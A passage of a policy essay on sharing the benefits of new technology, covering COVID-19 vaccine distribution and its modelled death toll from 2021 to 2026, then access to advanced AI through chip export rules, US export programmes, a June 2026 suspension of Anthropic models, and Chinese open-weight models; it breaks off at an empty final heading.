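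The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2021. A government could keep doses for its residents until deaths from COVID-19 fell to about the level of a bad flu season. It should then send doses where they would do more good. Under this rule, the United States and Britain could have vaccinated their elderly people first during the deadly winter of 2020–21, but would have had to share doses before vaccinating everyone. But officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations told the Associated Press that no country would share vaccines until it had protected its own people, including teenagers.

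## 2021 to 2026: late sharing, its cost in lives and the attempt to write new rules

By June 2021 more than half of American adults were fully vaccinated, and many clinics had more doses than people who wanted them. The United States then began to give vaccines away on a large scale. President Biden had already promised 80 million doses from American stocks, and on 10 June he announced that the government would buy another 500 million from Pfizer for poorer countries. At a summit in Cornwall that weekend, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, pledged 870 million doses over the following year and aimed to deliver half of them by the end of 2021. In September Biden raised the American total to about 1.1 billion.

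### Doses promised and doses delivered

The People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, calculated in October 2021 that rich countries had delivered only 14 per cent of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised. Deliveries then sped up, and the United States had shipped about 400 million doses by late January 2022. It eventually gave away nearly 700 million, more than any other country. It fell short of the 1.1 billion it had promised largely because recipients had stopped asking for more.

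Many donated doses were close to expiry because governments had kept them in reserve until they were sure they would not need them for a new wave. If a vaccine keeps for six months and the donor holds it for four, the recipient has two months to clear it through customs, move it to clinics and find people to take it. In November 2021 COVAX and two African health bodies complained that donations were arriving with little notice and short shelf lives, and asked that doses arrive with at least ten weeks left before expiry. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, said that poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses that December, mainly because the doses would expire too soon. Nigeria destroyed over a million expired doses the same month.

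COVAX closed at the end of 2023. By that October it had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries, including 1.76 billion to 87 lower-income ones, according to Gavi (2023). It had almost reached its original goal of 2 billion doses, about two years late. COVAX supplied 66 per cent of the 625 million doses that the WHO's African region had received by June 2022, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*.

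### Chinese, Russian and Indian vaccines

China was supplying Indonesia, Turkey, Brazil and Chile by early 2021, when most Western doses were going to rich countries. Bridge Consulting, a Beijing firm that tracked the shipments, eventually counted roughly 1.8 billion Chinese doses sold abroad and 330 million pledged as gifts, about 15 per cent of the total.

The early sales still count as benefit-sharing, because for months few of these buyers could have obtained as many doses elsewhere. The vaccines also worked, though less well than Pfizer's or Moderna's. Alejandro Jara and colleagues (2021) followed about 10 million people in Chile and found that two doses of China's Sinovac vaccine were 66 per cent effective against illness and 86 per cent effective against death.

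Russia sold nearly all the Sputnik V vaccine it exported and often delivered late. Guatemala halved its order in July 2021 after waiting months for doses it had paid for. The WHO never approved the vaccine for emergency use. India exported about 66 million doses before its government halted shipments in spring 2021. Around 11 million were gifts, many to neighbours such as Bhutan and Nepal, and 36 million were commercial sales. Most of the rest went to COVAX.

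As well as competing with Chinese supplies, the United States tried to discredit them. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the American military had run a secret campaign to do so from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021. It identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that posed as Filipinos and attacked the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where some messages told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine.

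Former officials told Reuters that the campaign was meant to counter China's growing influence and to retaliate for Chinese claims that the United States had brought the virus to Wuhan. The Pentagon later acknowledged to the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and effectiveness. Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine as a result. Filipinos already had reason to distrust vaccines after a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine. But Sinovac's was the first COVID-19 vaccine available in the Philippines, and the campaign was still running when vaccination began there in March 2021. During those months the United States was also keeping its own doses at home.

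### Estimates of the lives lost

Researchers use epidemic models to estimate how many lives countries would have saved by sharing vaccines more equally. They fit a model to each country's recorded or estimated deaths, run it again with a different vaccine supply, and compare the results.

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories, excluding China. It estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021 based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Vaccines saved about 66 lives per 10,000 people in high-income countries and fewer than 3 per 10,000 in low-income ones.

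They then modelled what would have happened if countries had met two international vaccination targets. If every country that COVAX subsidised had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of its eligible population, another 156,900 people would have lived. If every country had reached 40 per cent, the WHO's target for the end of 2021, the number would have been 599,300. The model added these doses without taking any from richer countries.

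In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled different ways of dividing the same total supply. In their most generous scenario, 152 countries pooled all vaccines from the start of 2021 and shared them according to how many people in each country still needed one. This would have prevented 1.3 million deaths and cut mortality in low-income countries by 39 per cent. But mortality in high-income countries would have risen by 22 per cent if they had lifted restrictions on the same dates as they actually did.

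In a less demanding scenario, each country vaccinated everyone over 65 before it began to share. Moore and colleagues found that sharing at that point or earlier brought the largest gains. Waiting until a country had vaccinated everyone over 40 lost most of the benefit, because few countries got that far before mid-2021, and by then the virus had infected many people elsewhere. The American and G7 donations came around mid-2021.

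If rich countries had also kept restrictions for longer, the study's death rates imply that full sharing would have saved about 3.6 million lives. That figure is less convincing because the model assumes that more dangerous variants appear only once enough people have been infected, so fewer infections prevent the Delta variant from arising. Scientists have since traced Delta to samples taken in India in October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination.

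*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) models what would have happened if 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries had vaccinated people at the American rate. Indonesia, for example, would have had about 149,000 fewer deaths by October 2021. In a second scenario, each country starts vaccinating on 14 December 2020, when the United States began, but with no extra doses. The earlier start alone would have saved 38,000 lives in Indonesia.

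| Study | Change in the model | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | Countries subsidised by COVAX reach 20% coverage | 156,900 (range 147,800 to 165,400) |
| Watson and colleagues | All countries reach 40% coverage | 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400) |
| Moore and colleagues | All countries pool the existing supply from January 2021 | 1.3 million |
| Gozzi and colleagues | 20 poorer countries vaccinate at the American rate | 54% to 94% of deaths, depending on the country |
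| Gozzi and colleagues | The same 20 countries start when the United States did | 6% to 50% of deaths, depending on the country |

Only Moore and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a limited supply. Gozzi and colleagues' larger figures describe the harm done by scarcity as well as by unfair division, because the whole world could not have been vaccinated at the American rate in early 2021. The ranges around Watson and colleagues' estimates are misleadingly narrow because they leave out much of the uncertainty about how many people died. In low-income countries, their estimate of lives saved was nine times as high when based on excess deaths as when based on official death counts.

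John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated a far lower total of 2.5 million lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines worldwide between 2020 and 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4 million. Ioannidis said earlier estimates rested on "2021 speculations", according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*. Most of the gap between his team's total and that of Watson and colleagues comes from different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died. Watson and colleagues also included people protected because others around them were immune, but that group accounts for only a fifth of their total.

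If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, the number of deaths due to unequal supply must be lower too. Their total is about an eighth of Watson and colleagues' higher figure, and reducing the 599,300 avoidable deaths by the same proportion gives about 76,000. This is only a rough guide, since Ioannidis and colleagues did not model a different distribution of doses. Unequal supply probably led to between tens of thousands and more than a million avoidable deaths in 2021.

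The same uncertainty affects estimates of how many lives COVAX saved. Gavi credits the scheme with preventing more than 2.7 million of the 13.3 million deaths that vaccines averted in 92 poorer countries by the end of 2022. Health Policy Watch reported that COVAX doses accounted for three-quarters of the deaths averted in low-income countries. That share is more reliable than the totals, because it depends less on how deadly the virus was.

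### Whether supply was the real limit

By 2022 many countries could not use the vaccine they had. South Africa had asked manufacturers to delay deliveries in November 2021, and in February 2022 the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control said that logistics and reluctance had replaced supply as the main problem. Subsidised countries first said they would want nearly 550 million COVAX doses in 2023, then requested 120 million, according to Gavi (2023). COVAX still had $2.7 billion unspent in July 2023, when demand was "close to zero" (Usher (2023), in *Gavi commits USD 1.65 billion for COVID vaccines*). Yet only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had completed their first course of vaccination by May 2023, compared with 66 per cent worldwide, according to the COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership (2023).

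These figures are good evidence that more doses would have achieved little in 2022 and 2023, but weaker evidence that the same was true in early 2021. Julio Solís Arce and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in ten low- and middle-income countries, mostly before vaccines arrived, and found that 80 per cent were willing to take one, compared with 65 per cent in the United States. Delay probably reduced demand, because people who have recovered from the disease gain less from a vaccine. A WHO analysis estimated that about two-thirds of Africans had already had the virus by September 2021.

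Vaccination depended on distance as well as willingness. In a trial covering 150 remote communities in Sierra Leone, Niccolò Meriggi and colleagues (2024) sent nurses and vaccines to some villages and compared them with others. Vaccination rates rose by about 26 percentage points within three days, at a cost of $33 per person vaccinated. Donors had been slower to fund delivery than purchases. Gavi mobilised $1.6 billion to help countries deliver vaccines, while COVAX's fund for buying them raised more than $9.7 billion.

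Poor delivery weakens the estimates of deaths, because all three modelling studies assumed that countries would have used the extra doses. But it does not excuse the early imbalance, because a country cannot train staff and build public confidence for a shipment without knowing when it will arrive or how large it will be.

### Why self-interest did not produce the money

Economists had told rich countries that sharing vaccines would benefit their own economies. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, a January 2021 paper by Cem Çakmaklı and colleagues, combined a model of the epidemic with data on trade among 65 countries and 35 industries. An outbreak in one country keeps workers at home, which cuts the supply of parts to foreign factories and reduces demand for foreign goods. Rich economies could therefore bear up to 49 per cent of the pandemic's global cost in 2021 even if they vaccinated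 all their own people.

In May 2021 Ruchir Agarwal and Gita Gopinath of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a plan, costing about $50 billion, to vaccinate at least 40 per cent of people in every country by the end of 2021 and 60 per cent by mid-2022. The plan combined money for COVAX with donated doses, testing, treatment and free trade in vaccine materials. They estimated that ending the pandemic sooner would add $9 trillion to world output by 2025, and that rich economies would receive over 40 per cent of the gain.

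Free-riding, economists' usual explanation for such missed opportunities, cannot fully explain this one. A government free-rides when it waits for others to pay because it will benefit anyway, but on the IMF's figures, Canada alone could have paid the full $50 billion and come out well ahead. Rich countries stood to gain 40 per cent of $9 trillion, or $3.6 trillion. Canada produces about 3.5 per cent of the rich world's output, so a proportional share would be worth some $125 billion.

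Governments may have doubted the forecast. Rich economies grew by more than 5 per cent in 2021 while most of the world waited for vaccines, although they might have grown faster if others had been protected sooner. Voters would also have found the gains hard to see, because people rarely notice when a supply chain keeps working, but they would have seen the sacrifice at once. In the first half of 2021, money alone could buy few extra doses, so a government that wanted to help quickly had to give up vaccine that its own citizens were expecting.

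By 2022 doses were plentiful, but rich countries had lost interest. The wider international programme that included COVAX needed $23.4 billion for the year to September 2022, and by February it had received about $0.8 billion. The Biden administration asked Congress for $5 billion for the global response, but senators negotiating a smaller package that April left that money out.

Later research supports the general claim that vaccines were a bargain. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the vaccines cost $79.4 billion to develop and deliver and returned between $60 and $809 per dollar. The calculation uses Watson and colleagues' estimate of lives saved. If the true number were an eighth of that, the lowest return would still be about $7 per dollar. But this is the return on vaccinating people everywhere,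 and most of it went to the countries whose people got the vaccine, so it cannot show what a rich country gained by giving its doses away.

### Patents and know-how

Poorer countries also asked for permission to make vaccines themselves. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend its rules on patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property for COVID-19 products. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted.

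WTO members agreed to a much narrower decision in June 2022. It let developing countries authorise local firms to make patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and, for five years, export any share of the output. WTO rules already let governments override patents, but mostly to supply their home markets, so the main change was the freedom to export. The decision did not cover trade secrets, tests or treatments, and no country is known to have used it.

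Drug companies replied that a patent waiver would not raise production because it would not end the shortages of materials and trained staff. Moderna's case gives this argument some support, since the company promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic and no other manufacturer began selling a copy soon afterwards. But a patent does not include all the instructions for making a vaccine reliably by the million, and Moderna did not offer to teach other firms. AstraZeneca did share its methods with the Serum Institute of India, so such transfers were possible, and know-how was scarce partly because its owners chose not to share it.

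In June 2021, the WHO tried another approach. It announced a centre in Cape Town that would develop messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna made, and teach manufacturers in other countries to make them. Moderna declined to help, as did BioNTech, Pfizer's partner. By early 2022, scientists at Afrigen, a small South African company, had used published information about Moderna's vaccine to make their own version in the laboratory.

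The laboratory batch was made quickly, but it was far from being an approved product, and the market was disappearing. Aspen, a larger South African company with a licence to package and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in Africa, had received no orders by that spring. Moderna shelved its plan for a factory in Kenya in 2024, citing falling demand. The Cape Town centre turned to other diseases, including tuberculosis. Its work came too late for COVID-19, but the scientists it trained may shorten the wait for vaccines in a future pandemic.

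### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It is meant to settle how vaccines are divided before anyone knows which countries will need them most. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments as they make it. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

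Such a rule could have made a large difference in early 2021. A fifth of the doses used worldwide by early April would have been over 140 million, nearly four times what COVAX had delivered by the end of March. This comparison assumes that every manufacturer would have taken part and that governments would have allowed the exports. The agreement relies on contracts with companies, and it gives the WHO no power to overrule a government that blocks exports.

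In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, which companies need to design vaccines. Because poorer countries could withhold these, they would have leverage that they lack when they rely on donations. Indonesia used such leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories, objecting that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which makers of flu vaccines promise the WHO part of their output in a pandemic.

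Members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They had hoped to adopt it in May 2026 but did not, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal by African countries to keep samples and data under national or regional control. A manufacturer would have to accept the terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could see the samples or data.

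One objection is that companies may be able to get the sequences elsewhere and so would have little reason to sign. Pakistan, speaking for its region, replied that a sequence being available somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access. Indonesia told the same meeting that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still working on basic matters, including the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential and the role of laboratories and databases. After another round in November, members said they would aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

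The United States will not be bound by whatever they agree. President Trump began its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government, which controlled the first American-made doses in 2021, would have no duty under the agreement to release doses in a future pandemic.

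Washington also stopped funding Gavi. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the United States would withhold about $300 million a year, around 13 per cent of Gavi's funding, because Gavi ignored vaccine safety. He gave no evidence for this claim. In July 2026 the administration agreed to release $600 million that Congress had already approved, KSL reported in *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. Gavi had committed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative, although many studies have found no safety problem with it.

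The administration insisted that none of the money reach the WHO through Gavi, according to Astro Awani's *AS tegas tidak akan salur dana kepada WHO menerusi Gavi* (2026). The administration also expects to take back its seat on Gavi's board and says any further support will depend on performance and reform. As with PEPFAR, Congress had provided the money and the president's officials had held it back. Gavi spent more than a year cutting costs before the officials changed their minds.

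## Who has had access to advanced AI, 2018 to 2026

Private companies developed the most advanced AI models and made the first promises to share the gains. The American company OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, four and a half years before it released ChatGPT. The company promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter set no amounts, named no recipients and gave outsiders no way to enforce it.

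### OpenAI's profit cap and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI was purely a non-profit until 2019, when it set up a company to raise money and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million investment grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $4 billion.

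In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, then worth some $130 billion. It kept the power to appoint the company's directors and will get more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks.

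Whether the non-profit gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to a total of $1 trillion. If OpenAI were worth $1.2 trillion, the non-profit would have received $200 billion under the cap, while its 26 per cent stake would be worth $312 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, while its stake would be worth only $2.6 trillion. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the non-profit at about $1.35 trillion. The real total of the caps is not public, and the example ignores the extra shares, but it shows that the non-profit is better off if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse off if AI makes it richer than any company in history, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

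In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, who later wrote *Chips for Peace*, and five colleagues proposed a version for the whole industry. Under their Windfall Clause, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. In one illustrative schedule, the company pays nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or 8.5 per cent of its profits.

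Payments under the clause would begin when a company earned $120 billion in a year, which few companies have ever done, so an AI developer that signed in 2020 would have paid nothing for years. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

### Chips sorted by country

A country that wants to run advanced AI within its borders needs chips, and American companies design the best ones. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to these chips.

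| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland and most of Africa | Limited by a national cap |
| Third | China, Russia and about 20 others under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of processing performance through 2027. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, counted as about 15,800 units, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and technology. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Large American cloud companies could apply to build beyond it, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

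The first tier included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the repeal only in November 2026 and confirms that the government never enforced the rule.

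Washington then negotiated country by country, starting with rich buyers. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A year later it agreed to let Qatar obtain up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", now the administration's official term for AI.) Qatar's national AI company may buy 100,000 of the chips, and American companies will operate the data centres that house the other 200,000. The terms include controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities.

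The total is about one chip for every ten people in Qatar. The middle-tier cap would have allowed far fewer chips, especially for the national company. But Qatar is paying tens of billions of dollars and had agreed in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States. A poor country seems unlikely to get the same terms.

The rule that completed the repeal also introduced new limits. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials see a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they send, so an American company can equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can. The bureau also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting large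 amounts of computing power from data centres in other countries. These concerns are serious, since a Chinese military laboratory can use a chip in Malaysia as effectively as one in Shanghai. Still, companies from the five countries, which together have more than 600 million people, now need Washington's permission to obtain these chips.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is the closest thing the United States has to a policy for spreading AI abroad. Trump ordered it in July 2025 to get other countries to adopt American technology and standards and to "secure our continued technological dominance", in the words of the order as quoted by CyberScoop.

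Groups of companies, called consortia, assemble packages that the US government then promotes to foreign buyers. According to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), each package must cover five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networks;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
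4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care, farming or education.

A health ministry, for instance, might buy a complete system for reading X-rays, including the computing power to run it and a contractor to keep it secure, or it might buy only some of the layers. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and American owners should control the companies that supply the models. Chinese firms may not take part, and a consortium may not use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its own country. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) gives the example of the French developer Mistral providing the model in a package for France.

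The buyer pays, while the US government offers introductions to foreign officials, quicker review of export licences, and referrals to federal agencies that make loans or insure investments. The government guarantees none of this support, according to the call for proposals. A cheap federal loan would be a subsidy, but the programme offers no grants like the Marshall Plan's.

Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program when the first round closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said in July that this was three times as many as the department had expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). GPPi cites former Commerce officials who had expected far more.

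On 16 November the department approved the first 33 consortia. According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), 19 companies lead them, and selection is not an export contract. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages from a "menu". A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal and cannot offer all five layers. At the start of December, 16 months after Trump's order, no public record showed that a consortium had sold or delivered a package under the programme.

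If deliveries do come, many may not count as benefit-sharing. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The selection rules make such approvals more likely because they favour markets with proven demand where American and Chinese suppliers are competing, and companies already have strong reasons to sell there. A small, poor country that neither side is courting has a weaker claim under the rules, though American help would make the most difference there.

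The programme also conflicts with export controls. The government published its new licence requirement for Brazil and Indonesia three days after it approved the 33 packages. In August GPPi had named both countries as likely targets for the sales effort. Faster licensing for approved packages may reduce the conflict, but only for customers who buy those packages. According to GPPi, Washington could make access to restricted technology depend on buying American products across all five layers.

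### The ban on foreign users in June 2026

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were among the most capable models in the world in June 2026. They had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

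The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. They feared that hostile users could use the model for malicious purposes. The White House may also have had a second reason. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that the White House had acted "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos.

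Anthropic obeyed but objected on several grounds:

- The method it had seen was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known.
- Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.
- Nobody had shown the company a case in which the method led to harm.
- The same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new models from reaching the public.
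- The government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The company was defending its own product, and when it released Fable it had conceded that someone would probably find a general way past the safeguards one day. The complaint about process is harder to dismiss. The order arrived on a Friday evening without an explanation, so neither the company nor its customers could judge whether it was justified. But if the suspicion about China was the real reason, the government may have had grounds for keeping its evidence secret.

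No American ally is known to have received an exemption. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, who was at a G7 summit in France that week, asked for one for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) reports that an administration official told the New York Post that granting one would be "completely illogical", though the official was anonymous and the account is second-hand. Britain had an unusually good claim because its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

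Americans regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the recipients "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). He kept the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

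The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks itself, among other conditions, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. It would also let federal officials test future frontier models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways around safeguards. The company hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but no foreign government had helped make it.

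The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and older models could do much of the same work meanwhile. It probably did most harm in computer security, where Mythos was strongest. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban cut off people who defend computer networks in partner countries, and criticises Washington's repeated changes of course. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

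Allied governments had little to bargain with. In August, GPPi described a sense of urgency in Europe about dependence on American technology, which had been building for at least a year. It advised European governments to decide which dependencies they could accept and which they needed to reduce. Yet Germany and the European Union had joined Pax Silica, an American scheme to secure technology supply chains, in the same month as the ban. They had reason to join despite concerns about dependence, because European companies still wanted the best models and could not get them at home.

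### How far AI has spread through the market

Chatbots spread quickly with hardly any policy to share them, while governments argued over chips and frontier models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Alphabet said the following month that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Both companies offer free versions in most countries, although OpenAI does not serve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

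A new AI model is often available in Nairobi on the same day as in New York, whereas the delay for HIV drugs was seven years. One reason is that a chatbot's answer costs less to deliver than a pill. Another is that several companies were competing for users, so none could easily ignore a large country.

But use was much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Yan Liu and colleagues at the World Bank estimated from website traffic in 2025 that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. According to the International Telecommunication Union, about 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online, but only about 23 per cent in low-income ones. Together, these figures imply that ChatGPT users made up more than one in five of the whole population in high-income countries and about one in 600 in low-income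 ones. Website traffic misses some people who use an app or reach a model through another service, so the true gap may be smaller, though still wide.

In January 2026 Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that AI use had grown almost twice as fast in the richer Global North as in the Global South during the second half of 2025. Nearly 25 per cent of working-age people in the North used AI, compared with 14 per cent in the South. The South's figure is much higher than the World Bank's for low-income countries because it includes middle-income countries such as China and Brazil.

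Price is one cause of the gap in access. A standard ChatGPT subscription has long cost $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. That is 0.3 per cent of average income there, but it would be 24 per cent in a country with an average income of $1,000 a year. The free version removes this barrier for simple questions but limits use of the best models, so the gap is widest for the most valuable work.

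Companies sometimes charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India, ChatGPT Go, for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. That November it began giving a free year of the plan to Indians who signed up during a promotion. Google's partner Reliance Jio, an Indian telephone company, offered its customers 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan. These offers saved users money and were also a way to win customers in the largest market open to American AI companies. No comparable offer reached most people in countries such as Niger or Malawi.

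Few countries can run advanced models on their own machines. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The rest have to rent computing power abroad, where another government decides who may use it.

### Chinese open-weight models and AI diplomacy

Chinese companies have given away some of their best models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. Alibaba and Moonshot have released strong models too. American companies, notably Meta with its Llama models, had done this earlier, and OpenAI released two such models in August 2025. But by August 2026 GPPi was describing several Chinese open-weight models as close to the technological frontier and widely adopted around the world.

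Running R1 costs money, even if the model itself is free. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than eight H100 chips can hold. A university or a start-up can afford to rent a machine with enough memory for a few hours, but a village clinic could not. Smaller versions run on a laptop but are much less capable.

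Free Chinese models are still valuable to other countries. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages, which it had previously built on American models. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa were two to four times as likely as people elsewhere to use DeepSeek. It attributed this partly to the service being free and partly to promotion through companies such as Huawei.

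A downloaded copy also gives its owner some independence from the model's developer. DeepSeek's models avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, so the American company Perplexity retrained R1 in 2025 to answer questions about them. No outside company could have retrained Fable 5 this way, because it runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control.

Chinese companies give models away partly for commercial reasons. A company that is behind can win users by giving away what the leader sells, and American chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to run a large online service worldwide. Alibaba has not given away its most powerful models, such as Qwen3-Max. Chinese companies may therefore share less if they take the lead.

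The Chinese government has made broader promises. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, which more than 140 countries sponsored. In September China promised ten training workshops by the end of 2025, and people from nearly 40 countries attended the first, in Shanghai. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It had launched by August 2026, according to GPPi, but is too new to have much of a record.

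China has delivered training and software more readily than hardware, because chip shortages and American pressure limit the hardware it can offer. Huawei makes the country's best AI chips but cannot make enough of them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei chips in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, after the US government had warned companies against using the chips.

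### Sales, subsidies and gifts

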